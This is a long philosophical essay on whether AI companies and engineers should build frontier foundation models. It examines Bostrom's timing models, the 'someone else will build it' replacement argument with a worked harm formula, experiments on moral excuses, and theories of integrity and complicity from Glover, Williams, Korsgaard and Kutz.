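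Suppose we count only people who already exist, and that they have 40 years left on average but would have 1,000 if building succeeded. Building then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96%. Bostrom's simplest model gives 97%, which he does not put forward as an acceptable risk. His fuller models allow for progress in safety, for quality of life, and for people valuing later years less, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. For many of the settings he tries, though, developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which would mean withholding a finished model for a time.

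More modest assumptions can also favour building. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that risks of a few percent from artificial general intelligence (AGI) could easily turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. It also implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, which seems a good reason not to leave the decision to a few executives.

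Amodei expects AI to produce more candidate drugs, more effective ones, and treatments for diseases that have never been treated successfully. Patients who die while a developer holds back cannot benefit from a later cure. Amodei admits that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed up drug development, and he warns that the speedup could overload drug regulators, who typically spend seven to eight years on a candidate. If he is right about the regulators, building a model sooner would save fewer lives than it appears to.

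Foundation models have already produced some benefits. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which its developers could then repair. Without the model, someone would have had to find the flaws another way, or they would have gone undiscovered. The same ability is useful to attackers, but the security customers OpenAI approved could still use the model for defence. Forgone benefits are therefore a stronger argument against abandoning a model than against restricting it.

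Critics of Bostrom object mainly to what his calculation leaves out. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter predicted that people would quote the calculation to support acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that it examines one moral stance, which could be part of a more plausible view.

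That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means the result can't settle whether to build. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He rejects acceleration even though he is 58 and so, by Bostrom's arithmetic, has more to gain from haste than most people.

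### Engineers and doctors

The ACM's code makes several of these grounds professional duties. Computing professionals should avoid harm, put the public good first and take "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. They should report dangers, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the ACM advises that "the best option may be to not implement the system". Professionals should ultimately use their own ethical judgment to decide whether to accept an assignment, so an engineer who refuses one on ethical grounds is following the code.

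Doctors have similar duties, but other people have more power to enforce them. Medical researchers in the United States generally need a review board's approval before starting, as well as their subjects' consent. The ACM requires engineers who intend a harm to ensure that it is "ethically justified" but does not require anyone else to agree. A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence. The ACM can discipline its members, but nobody has to be a member to train a foundation model.

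Doctors also have particular patients, who can refuse treatment and may suffer if the doctor refuses to treat them. An engineer who turns down a project usually abandons no particular person. This makes refusing easier for engineers, and perhaps too easy, because the people a medical model would have saved are just as real even though nobody can name them.

Rogaway doubts that codes of ethics have had much effect. The National Society of Professional Engineers has told its members since 1964 to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, yet American companies have never had trouble recruiting hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers to build weapons. Many of those engineers may have believed that weapons protected the public, in which case they were following the code as they understood it. A code can at least help someone who already wants to refuse. Scientific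 American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who said, after reading the ACM's code, "Now I know what to tell my boss".

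## "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A company may have a good reason not to build a model and still doubt that refusing would achieve anything. People use the replacement argument to settle that doubt in favour of building. With the timing written in, it has four premises:

Premise 1: If we do not build this model, another developer will.

Premise 2: The other developer will build it as soon as we would have.

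Premise 3: The results will be no better than if we had built it.

Premise 4: Only a difference in outcome could give us a reason to refrain.

Conclusion: We have no reason to refrain.

Even someone who accepts Premise 4, the ethical claim, can doubt the three forecasts before it.

### Checking the forecasts

Premise 1 is most plausible when the model is a small step beyond what several companies already sell. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google cancelled such a model, customers could soon get an equivalent from one of the others. The premise is less plausible for an unusual model, such as one trained on data that only one company owns or one that relies on a method nobody else has thought of. It also has to be about the specific capability at issue. A company worried that its next model could design pathogens needs to know whether a rival's model could do the same, and it can't learn that from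 a general forecast that someone will build "advanced AI".

The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose four companies would each prefer to stop, but each expects the other three to carry on. All four build, and each can point to the others as proof that its forecast was right. An outsider could not easily tell this apart from a race between four companies that would have built anyway.

When a developer declines to build a model, a competitor almost never replaces it immediately. A rival that would finish a similar model on the same day must already be training it, so it isn't a replacement. A company that steps in has to notice the gap, then find the chips and staff to fill it. The delay is useful if people use it to prepare, such as by repairing security flaws or passing a law. If nobody prepares, the same harm may arrive later, and people who would have benefited from the model also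 have to wait.

People often assert a stronger form of premise 3, that the replacement would be worse. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote him as an example of the replacement argument and comment that such claims may often be mere excuses. A seller has an interest in believing that its competitors are worse, and if two AI companies each think the other would build the more harmful model, at least one is wrong.

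The replacement could also turn out better. If a company explains publicly why it cancelled a model, its rivals get a chance to fix the problem before they build theirs.

### A formula

A rough formula combines the three forecasts:

harm averted by refusing = *H* − *p*(*H′* − *ht*)

- *H* is the harm if the company builds the model.
- *p* is the probability that another developer takes its place.
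- *H′* is the harm from the other developer's version, if it arrived without delay.
- *t* is the delay in months.
- *h* is the harm that each month of delay avoids.

The expression in brackets is the harm from the rival's version minus the harm the delay prevents. Multiplying it by *p* gives the expected harm if the company refuses, and subtracting that from *H* gives the harm averted by refusing. If the result is negative, refusing makes things worse. All the harms should be net of benefits, since otherwise refusing would appear better in nearly every case.

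In an invented example, building would do 100 units of harm. If the developer refuses, there is a 0.9 chance that a rival builds a replacement three months later, and each month of delay avoids 2 units. If the rival's version is equally harmful, the expected harm after a refusal is 0.9 × (100 − 6), or 84.6, so refusing averts 15.4 units. If the rival's version would do 130 units of harm, the expected harm is 0.9 × (130 − 6), or 111.6, so refusing adds 11.6 units.

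| Chance of a replacement | Rival's version equally harmful | Rival's version 30% more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53.0 averted | 38.0 averted |
| 0.8 | 24.8 averted | 0.8 averted |
| 0.9 | 15.4 averted | 11.6 added |
| 1.0 | 6.0 averted | 24.0 added |

If the rival's model would be equally harmful, refusing averts some harm unless the rival is certain to build it and the delay has no value. Of the 15.4 units averted, 10 come from the one-in-ten chance that nobody builds the model and 5.4 come from the delay. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that refusing is pointless because someone else will probably build the model. The benefit of refusing may still be small.

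With the worse rival, the break-even probability is 100/124, or about 0.81. To justify refusing, a company has to believe that the chance of a replacement is lower than this, or that the delay would be much longer than three months. At a probability of 0.9, the delay would have to be over nine months. The result also depends heavily on how much worse the rival is. With the other numbers unchanged, refusing breaks even when the rival's version does about 117 units of harm. I doubt that anyone can estimate the harm from an unbuilt model to within 17%, so a company that relies on this calculation can probably choose an estimate that gives the answer it wants.

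### One developer more or fewer

This argument works best when only one developer is needed. A government that wants one supplier for a weapons system will go to the next bidder if the first withdraws, and that bidder would otherwise have built nothing. Frontier AI is mostly different, because OpenAI and Google build their models whether or not Anthropic builds one. If Anthropic refused, nobody would need to replace it, and there would be one fewer developer.

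The relevant comparison is then between the total harm from all developers with the company in the market and without it. Suppose the company's model would do 100 units of harm and its rivals' models 200, making 300. If the company stays out and its customers move to rivals who treat them no better or worse, the total is still 300. It might fall to 285 if the rivals also felt less hurried and released their models later, or rise to 330 if they were less careful with the customers they gained.

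Even if another company would build foundation models anyway, a company's decision to build them can affect how fast its rivals move. An additional competitor can show that an approach works, compete for the same customers and give other companies a reason to release sooner. It is then partly responsible for its rivals' schedule. Dropping out could also speed rivals up, if it frees chips and engineers for them.

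Whether the harms add up also matters. Suppose four developers each run an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. With three developers, it is about 14.3%. The fourth developer's refusal would remove 4.3 percentage points of risk, nearly the 5 points it would remove if it were the only developer, so the existence of the other three is hardly an excuse for building.

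However, the risks may not be independent. If all four use the same training method and it fails either for everyone or for no one, the fourth developer adds almost no risk. So a company that uses the replacement argument should believe that its model is dangerous in the same way as its rivals' models, and for the same reasons. Companies that advertise a distinctive approach to AI will find this hard to claim.

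### Beans

People make a more general version of the argument about competitors when they discuss voting, pollution and famine relief. They say that it would be better if nobody did something, but that it makes no difference if they do it themselves. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover defends the consequentialist view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. On this view, an action that truly changes nothing is not wrong, so working in a chemical weapons laboratory would be permissible if someone else would otherwise do exactly the same work with the same results. But Glover thinks people are often mistaken when they say their actions change nothing.

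Some of them have what he calls a size illusion. A donor correctly thinks that a gift won't make a significant difference to a famine, then starts to think that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it may save a life. An AI engineer can make the same mistake. Resigning won't stop the industry, but it might keep one badly tested feature out of one product.

Others ignore harms that are too small to notice. In Glover's best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit could claim to have harmed nobody, but together they have taken all 10,000 beans and the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, which is one person's lunch. He calls this the Principle of Divisibility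 and applies it where contributions add up gradually. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold, and votes beyond the number needed to win change nothing.

The bean example is a good answer to a developer that says its share of some gradual harm, such as the spread of machine-written spam, is too small to matter. It is a weaker answer to the replacement argument. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps one more bean, but if a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to take his place, the villagers lose just as much. The Principle of Divisibility divides harm among the people who cause it, while the replacement argument is about whether there would have been less harm without one of them.

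In Glover's account of spirals, a political party that loses support looks less worth voting for and so loses more. A vote for a losing candidate can therefore still help by slowing the decline. A refusal to build foundation models might start a spiral in the other direction, by building support for further refusals. If one respected laboratory stops, staff elsewhere may find it easier to object, and a second laboratory may find it easier to stop. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be among frontier developers, and a refusal that everyone ignores could discourage the next one.

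Glover also considers what would happen if people generally believed that it is fine to do apparently wrong things when doing so makes no difference. They would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments, so perhaps those who hold the belief should keep it to themselves, but with AI it is already public.

### Chickens and T-shirts

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that consequentialists can condemn many of these actions without dividing up the harm. His main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold, so most purchases change nothing. But a buyer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, which works out at one chicken's suffering on average. Kagan assumes that this suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating the chicken,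 so the purchase does more harm than good in expectation.

More generally, if *n* people act, they share a total benefit *g*, and one of them triggers a total harm *B*. The expected value of each person's action is *g*/*n* − *B*/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefit, however large *n* is, because a smaller chance of being the trigger goes with a larger harm.

Kagan then corrects a detail that matters for AI. If shoppers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have done so after 66 sales. None of the 67 shoppers made a difference, including the one who bought the fiftieth chicken. Individual purchases matter only when the total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case the butcher would have ordered less if any one of the shoppers had not bought a chicken. The same reasoning applies to a harmful capability that needs just one developer.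 If exactly one company is willing to build it, that company's refusal prevents the whole harm, but if two are willing, neither can prevent it alone.

He also imagines a phone call from the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper now knows that a 67th purchase will be harmless, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others. People who use the replacement argument in effect claim the same certainty, but they usually don't have it. A developer can read its rivals' announcements and estimate their chip purchases, but it can't be certain what they would do if it dropped out, and Kagan's reasoning applies to the remaining uncertainty.

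Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that uncertainty is not enough. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, this threshold means that each buyer should expect to cause about one extra T-shirt to be printed. But anyone who knows how Richard's business works can see that sales are very unlikely to reach 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is practically zero.

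Budolfson argues that real supply chains resemble Richard's more than the butcher's. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, ranchers adjust how much they feed their cattle, and these buffers absorb the effect of one shopper. Even small buffers can do this if they are reliable. The chance of making a difference depends mainly on the distance to the nearest threshold, so it is a mistake to assume it is one in *n*.

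I think Budolfson is right that there is no general shortcut and that we have to look at the mechanism. For AI, the answer then depends on who is refusing. A single subscriber who cancels is like the T-shirt buyer, since no company changes its training plans over one subscription. An engineer's resignation may matter more, depending on how the company is staffed. Suppose a training run slips by ten weeks for every ten engineers a company loses. If nobody knows how close the company is to the next delay, each resignation delays the run by one week on average. But if the company always hires a few more engineers than it needs, the first resignations may cause no delay.

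A shopper is one of millions of customers, but a frontier developer has only a few serious competitors, and they watch each other's releases closely. If one of the three leading companies cancelled its next model, the others would hear about it and might well react. The supply-chain buffers that Budolfson says can absorb one shopper's choice are therefore a poor excuse for the company, though a refusal that rivals notice can still fail to prevent the harm.

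Budolfson points out an odd consequence of his argument. If buffers make it harmless to buy factory-farmed meat, farmers could make their product less objectionable by deliberately wasting more animals. Likewise, an AI company could make it harmless to work there by keeping a long list of applicants ready to step in. Budolfson considers such cases a problem for consequentialism. Someone who thinks the applicant list is a ridiculous excuse for working there probably doesn't believe Premise 4.

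### Taking the job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applies the replacement argument to careers and defends some surprising jobs. In his first example, Sophie could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone almost as good, who might save nine. Taking the job would then save only one extra life a week. She may do more good by taking a high-paying job and donating much of her salary, because whoever would otherwise have that job would probably donate little.

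The same reasoning makes some harmful jobs look better. If Sophie turns down a post as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts and does no more harm than her replacement would, she makes nobody worse off, and her donations make their recipients better off. MacAskill argues that even the people most exposed to climate change would want her to accept if they understood the situation.

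Carbon dioxide is a convenient example because it mixes in the atmosphere and affects the same people whoever emits it. MacAskill accepts that many harms are different. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt people her replacement would not have hurt, so some of her victims are worse off because of her. He thinks taking the job can still be better than refusing it if she reduces the total harm, or if her donations do much more good than she does harm. AI companies are more like the trader. Different models have different flaws, and someone misled about a medicine by one company's chatbot might have got a correct answer from another's.

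MacAskill's strongest example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have and used the money to save about 1,200 Jews. People admire him for this, so working for an evil organisation cannot always be wrong. But the example gives only limited support to someone building frontier models. Schindler reduced harm partly by running his factories inefficiently, whereas a developer has to do its job well to stay at the frontier, and its success may make its rivals move faster.

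Even MacAskill doesn't apply the replaceability argument to "reprehensible" careers, such as drug dealing and contract killing, although other people would presumably take those jobs too. He expects that a morally sensitive person couldn't go through with such work and that doing it would discredit earning money to give away. He also accepts that there are strong reasons against it apart from its results. So he relies on the argument only after deciding that a job isn't too bad, and people dispute whether building powerful AI meets that condition.

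It is also hard in practice to work out who replaces whom. Todd (2012) pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that the person who fills a vacancy usually leaves another vacancy for someone else to fill, and so on. A proper comparison must cover the whole chain. If a company declines to build a model and a rival builds it instead, the rival has to take chips and engineers from something else, which may have been better or worse than the model.

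The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded, later became more cautious about the idea. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advised readers to press anyone who claims to have little impact because they are replaceable, since being confident of this takes a much more detailed analysis. It suggested asking an employer what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also said that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not especially replaceable. If so, the engineers with the most influence over a frontier model are the least able to justify their work by saying that someone else would do it.

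MacAskill himself mentions that morally controversial jobs often pay more because fewer people want them. This is evidence that refusals have an effect. Each engineer who turns down a weapons company may be replaced, but their refusals together make weapons more expensive.

### The excuse in the laboratory

Economists have studied how readily people use this excuse. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a healthy mouse. When people decided alone, about 46% let the mouse die for €10. In a market where each sale killed a mouse, about 76% of sellers would accept €10 or less. In the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Armin Falk suggested that traders can tell themselves that somebody else will buy or sell if they don't. Market and individual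 decisions differed little for goods with no moral significance, which people need no excuse to trade.

Other economists dispute this interpretation, and Breyer and Weimann (2013) argue in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results support the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect, but after adding further versions of the experiment, they found that it came from repeated play. People in the market made the decision many times, while people deciding alone made it once. So the 2013 experiment is weak evidence about markets, and it also didn't isolate the replacement excuse from other features of trading.

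The later experiment by Falk and colleagues is a better test, because it changed little except whether one person's refusal was enough to save a mouse. They recruited 252 people, mostly students. In one version, each person could either take €10 and have one mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. In the other, groups of eight people were responsible for eight mice and decided simultaneously. Anyone who chose the money got €10, but if even one person did so, all eight mice died. The researchers showed everyone a video of mice being gassed so that they would understand what they were choosing.

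They then repeated the experiment with 481 people and a children's cancer charity. People deciding alone could keep €10 or send €15 to the charity. Each group of eight could send €120, but only if all eight gave up the money. In some groups, members decided one after another and could see the earlier choices.

| Experiment | How people decided | Participants | Took the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% |
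| Mice | In groups, simultaneously | 128 | 58.6% |
| Charity | Alone | 121 | 39.7% |
| Charity | In groups, simultaneously | 120 | 58.3% |
| Charity | In groups, one after another | 240 | 72.1% |

Individual behaviour changed moderately, but the effect on the outcome was extreme. All the mice in the group version died. None of the groups that decided simultaneously donated, and two of the 30 groups that decided in turn did.

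People's choices depended strongly on whether they thought they could make a difference. Falk and colleagues explain that people who care only about results weigh the deaths by the chance that refusing would prevent them. Someone who would demand €50 to let the mice die if the decision were entirely theirs will therefore take €10 once they think that chance is at most one in five. The researchers estimated from participants' choices and stated beliefs that only about 9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone. They also estimated that the average participant considered the deaths as bad as losing €71, so most participants took part in a trade that they themselves thought was very bad.

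The excuse was also true. In every charity group whose members decided simultaneously, at least two people took the money, so no single person could have saved the donation by refusing. The charity still lost €120 that it would have received if all eight had refused. People overestimated their own influence. When they decided again after learning the first round's outcome, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

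In both experiments, about 18% of the participants who were sure they couldn't make a difference still turned down the money. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but Falk and colleagues think most were following a moral principle.

*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper by Bartling and Özdemir, reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else would otherwise do it. In the 2023 version, Bartling and Özdemir wrote only that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the effect. The finding is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence on its own.

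### From students to companies

None of these experiments involved companies, which differ from the participants in some ways that make refusing easier. Participants decided anonymously, couldn't talk to each other and collected their pay in sealed envelopes. Frontier developers are few and well known, their executives can discuss their plans within the limits of competition law, and newspapers report what they did.

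Other differences make refusing harder for a company than for a participant. A participant who refused gave up €10, and nobody else received more because of it. A company that refuses may lose customers and staff to rivals that go ahead, and it has investors who never agreed to the sacrifice. Each person inside the company can also say that someone else would do the work if they refused. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses, said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

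The groups that decided in turn are probably most like companies, which can see what their rivals have released. As long as nobody in a group had taken the money, roughly a third of those whose turn came took it. Once someone had, about 95% of the rest did too. In the first round, 43.3% of the people who went first took the money, much like people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% did. Most of those who had held back in the first round had seen someone after them destroy the donation anyway. A laboratory might draw the same lesson after delaying a model and watching a competitor release one. But this is a guess based on 30 students in each round, and a laboratory might know more about its rivals than the students knew about strangers.

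If Bartling and Özdemir's original result on norms holds outside the laboratory, the professional codes that Bommasani and colleagues placed hope in could help even without changing anyone's forecast about competitors, because engineers would stop treating the forecast as an excuse. That seems most likely for things nearly everyone already condemns, such as training a model specifically to design biological weapons. There is no comparable agreement about building the next general-purpose model, so "someone else will build it" remains a socially acceptable reason to give.

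## Reasons to refuse that do not depend on the outcome

Someone can accept every forecast in the replacement argument and still reject its ethical premise, that the only reason to refuse is that refusing would change the outcome. Glover, writing in 1975 when the South African police were notorious for their brutality, points out that somebody will always be willing to work as their chief torturer. Hardly anyone thinks this makes it acceptable to apply for the job, which makes the premise look doubtful.

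A person can reject the view that only outcomes matter and still give outcomes some weight. Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), argues that an action can be right even if an alternative would have left the world in a better state. He does not claim that any action is right or wrong whatever the consequences, and he finds it unclear how anyone could trust a list of such actions without supernatural backing. An engineer can therefore refuse to build a model, accept that the results may be somewhat worse, and still agree that refusing would be wrong if the results were bad enough.

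### George and Jim

Williams shared the book with J. J. C. Smart, who defended utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness. One of Williams's two examples against it could almost be about an AI engineer. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a young chemist with no scruples who would probably push the work along faster, which is partly why he wants George to take it. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

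In the other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of killing one of the prisoners. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

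A utilitarian has to say that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious. Williams concludes that the utilitarian is wrong about George and probably right about Jim, but he denies that adding up the results is enough to settle either case.

Bernard Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He accepts that if Jim refuses to shoot one prisoner to save the others, the prisoners' relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But Jim would not have made them happen. Pedro and the captain have plans of their own, and if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. Likewise, a company that builds a dangerous model after a more careful rival drops out has made its own decision.

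The rest of Williams's argument is about the commitments people build their lives around, such as causes, careers and other people. He thinks happiness depends on caring about these for their own sake. If George must abandon his opposition to chemical weapons whenever doing so would have better consequences overall, then other people's plans, including those of the keen young chemist, determine what he does with his life. This is an attack on George's integrity because it separates his actions from the convictions they should come from.

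Williams's argument does not depend on George being miserable in the laboratory. A utilitarian could count that misery too, weighing one man's feelings against everything else. Nor does the argument depend on the example George would set, since hardly anyone is watching him. A frontier developer has a much larger audience, but an argument from its influence on others depends on outcomes.

Williams is less clear about why he reaches different conclusions in the two cases, and mostly raises questions. He asks whether a strong objection to killing people is basically an objection to their being killed. If it is, Jim's own objection favours shooting one man to save nineteen. He also asks how much it matters that the prisoners are standing in front of Jim, while the people George's research might harm are hypothetical or far away. He adds that George's wife has some reason to care about George's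 integrity, whereas the prisoners rightly have no interest in Jim's.

Building a foundation model is more like George's case in most of these respects. Nobody can identify the people at risk or promise that a given number of them will live if an engineer takes the job, and those people haven't begged anyone to build. But far more than twenty people could die. A company that thinks it is in Jim's position has to believe that building will reliably prevent something worse, which is a stronger claim than saying its rivals are careless.

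Integrity is also an awkward reason to refuse because it can equally be a reason to build. An engineer who has wanted since childhood to cure diseases with AI would betray that commitment by quitting, while an engineer who has never cared much either way has no reason of integrity to quit or stay. Integrity is a reason not to make objectors act against their convictions, but it isn't evidence that those convictions are correct. It also applies only to a company's founders and staff, who can build their lives around a cause, and not to the company itself.

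### What a person can endorse

Bommasani and colleagues give one sentence to the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whom they cite for the claim that people have reason not to build what they cannot endorse as right. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard asks what makes a movement somebody's action instead of just something that happens in them. She argues that because people have conflicting desires, an action is fully a person's own only if the whole person stands behind it, which requires a principle. On her account, people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they can endorse, and someone who acts against those principles is, to that extent, failing at being an agent.

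Suppose an engineer believes that nobody should build a certain model, but builds it because a competitor would. He is acting on a principle he rejects, whatever the competitor plans to do. But a colleague may sincerely believe that a careful company should build the model before a careless one does, and in that case she is acting on a principle she accepts. So far, Korsgaard's argument counts only against people who build models against their own principles.

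However, she thinks sincerity isn't enough. Following Kant, she holds that a principle can unify a person only if everyone could act on it. Many philosophers doubt this, since a ruthless person can seem perfectly unified. But someone who doesn't accept her theory of agency can still ask whether everyone could follow a principle.

### A rule for everyone

Suppose four companies all follow the rule "build a dangerous model only if another company would build it anyway". They all obey the rule if all four build, because the others would have gone ahead without any one of them. They also all obey it if none of them builds. The rule therefore permits both the worst result and the best, so anyone who thinks it would be terrible for all four to build has a good reason to look for a different rule.

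Glover is unimpressed by the question "what if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how you describe "that". He reports an argument by the philosopher David Lyons that a fair description has to include everything that affects the results. It would be bad if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but on Lyons's argument the question is what would happen if every qualified scientist took such work when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. The answer then tends to be the same as for one scientist alone, that it makes no difference.

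Lyons's point is convincing when the replacements are many applicants who will take the job whatever rule the scientist follows. It is less convincing for the four companies, because each one's replacements are the other three, who are following the same rule. The rule is supposed to govern what those three do, so it seems wrong to treat their behavior as fixed when judging the rule.

Other philosophers have proposed limits on which facts about other people may go into the description of an act. Glover replies that following a test that ignores what others will really do can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that did. This is a strong objection to the view that the universalising argument obliges a company to stop alone whatever happens, but it does not justify the original rule. A company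 that accepts the argument should at least try to change what its rivals would do, and should not cite their behaviour as though the company had no part in it.

Fairness becomes relevant once some companies have held back. Glover thinks it is unfair to slack off when a group is pushing a car, because the others have to push harder, but he doesn't think it is unfair to skip a vote when one's party will win anyway. But according to lecture notes from Pomona College, failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. This disagreement hardly matters for AI companies, because a company that builds while its rivals hold back can take their customers, which is unfair even by Glover's narrower standard.

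### Taking part

According to Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the Berkeley legal philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects two common assumptions: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it occurred. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that the first assumption leaves nobody accountable for many of the worst things that groups do, because groups consist of individuals and no individual makes a difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not taken part.

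Kutz instead holds people accountable for a collective wrong when they intentionally take part in it. He calls this state of mind a participatory intention, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* defines as an individual's intention with a collective content. For example, a navigator intends to do his part in the crew's bombing of the city. Engineers who pretrain a model have intentions of this kind, because most of their daily tasks make sense only as contributions to what the team is building. If building it is wrong, they are complicit even if someone else would have done their share.

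In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) applied the idea to US government lawyers who wrote memos after the September 11 attacks arguing that laws against torture did not cover certain interrogations. He considers the lawyers tainted by the abuse, even though he thinks much of it would probably have happened if they had refused to approve it, and some may have happened before they wrote the memos.

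In that article, Kutz argues against John Gardner, another legal philosopher, who thinks that accomplices do make a difference. On Gardner's view, someone who lends a burglar tools contributes to the burglary committed with them, even if the burglar could have managed a similar one without them. Kutz replies that the law also punishes people whose help was superfluous, such as a friend who supplies a spare set of tools in case the first set breaks. The replacement argument is weak on either view. If Gardner is right, an engineer has helped to cause the harm done by the model they work on, even if a rival's model would have done similar harm to other people.

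But a participatory intention alone seems too little to make someone complicit. Someone who sits at home hoping to be part of a burglary, and does nothing that could help, is hardly an accomplice. Kutz partly allows for this by requiring that the act could have made a difference.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a physician who has done humanitarian work, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They judge it by how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acted, how much the act contributed or might have contributed, and how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also accept that being complicit can be right on balance. Aid workers in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide knew that some of its perpetrators controlled the camps and profited from the aid, but leaving meant abandoning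 people who needed food and medicine.

The graded account is more useful to someone choosing a job, because almost everyone in a modern economy is complicit in something. But neither account can show that building a foundation model is wrong. People can only be complicit in something that is already wrong, so the case against building the model needs other grounds, such as the harm it would do or the lack of consent from the people it endangers.

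### One component, safety work and a reckless successor

An engineer might write the software that keeps thousands of chips working together during pretraining, yet have no influence over what the model learns. Kutz opens his book with similar cases. One of them, listed by the blogger georgia15, is helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. If pretraining the model is wrong, the engineer takes part in the wrong, however small her contribution. On Lepora and Goodin's approach, she would still be much less to blame than the executive who approved the project, especially if nobody told her about the dangers. A cook in the company canteen, who intends only to make lunch, has at most a very remote share in the wrong.

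*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes instead that a person may be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. The engineer could write much the same software for a weather service, but someone who plans how the company will beat its rivals to the next model has a job only because the company is racing. The planner seems more deeply implicated, even if the engineer contributes more to the training run.

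A safety researcher at the same company may want it to slow down while knowing that good safety work helps it to release models sooner. Criminal law varies in how it treats comparable people. Kutz explains that in Britain a person can be an accomplice by doing something they know will tend to help a crime, while the dominant American rule requires an intention to help. By analogy, the researcher would be an accomplice to the race under the British rule but not under the American one. In Kutz's own theory, a person who helps with a wrong they do not mean to promote is facilitating it, which is separate from joint action. That description fits a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results, but it fits less well if the researcher's task is to get the model through its tests by the launch date.

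The researcher seems somewhat complicit but may be justified anyway. The researcher still has to forecast outcomes to judge whether the work does enough good to justify that complicity.

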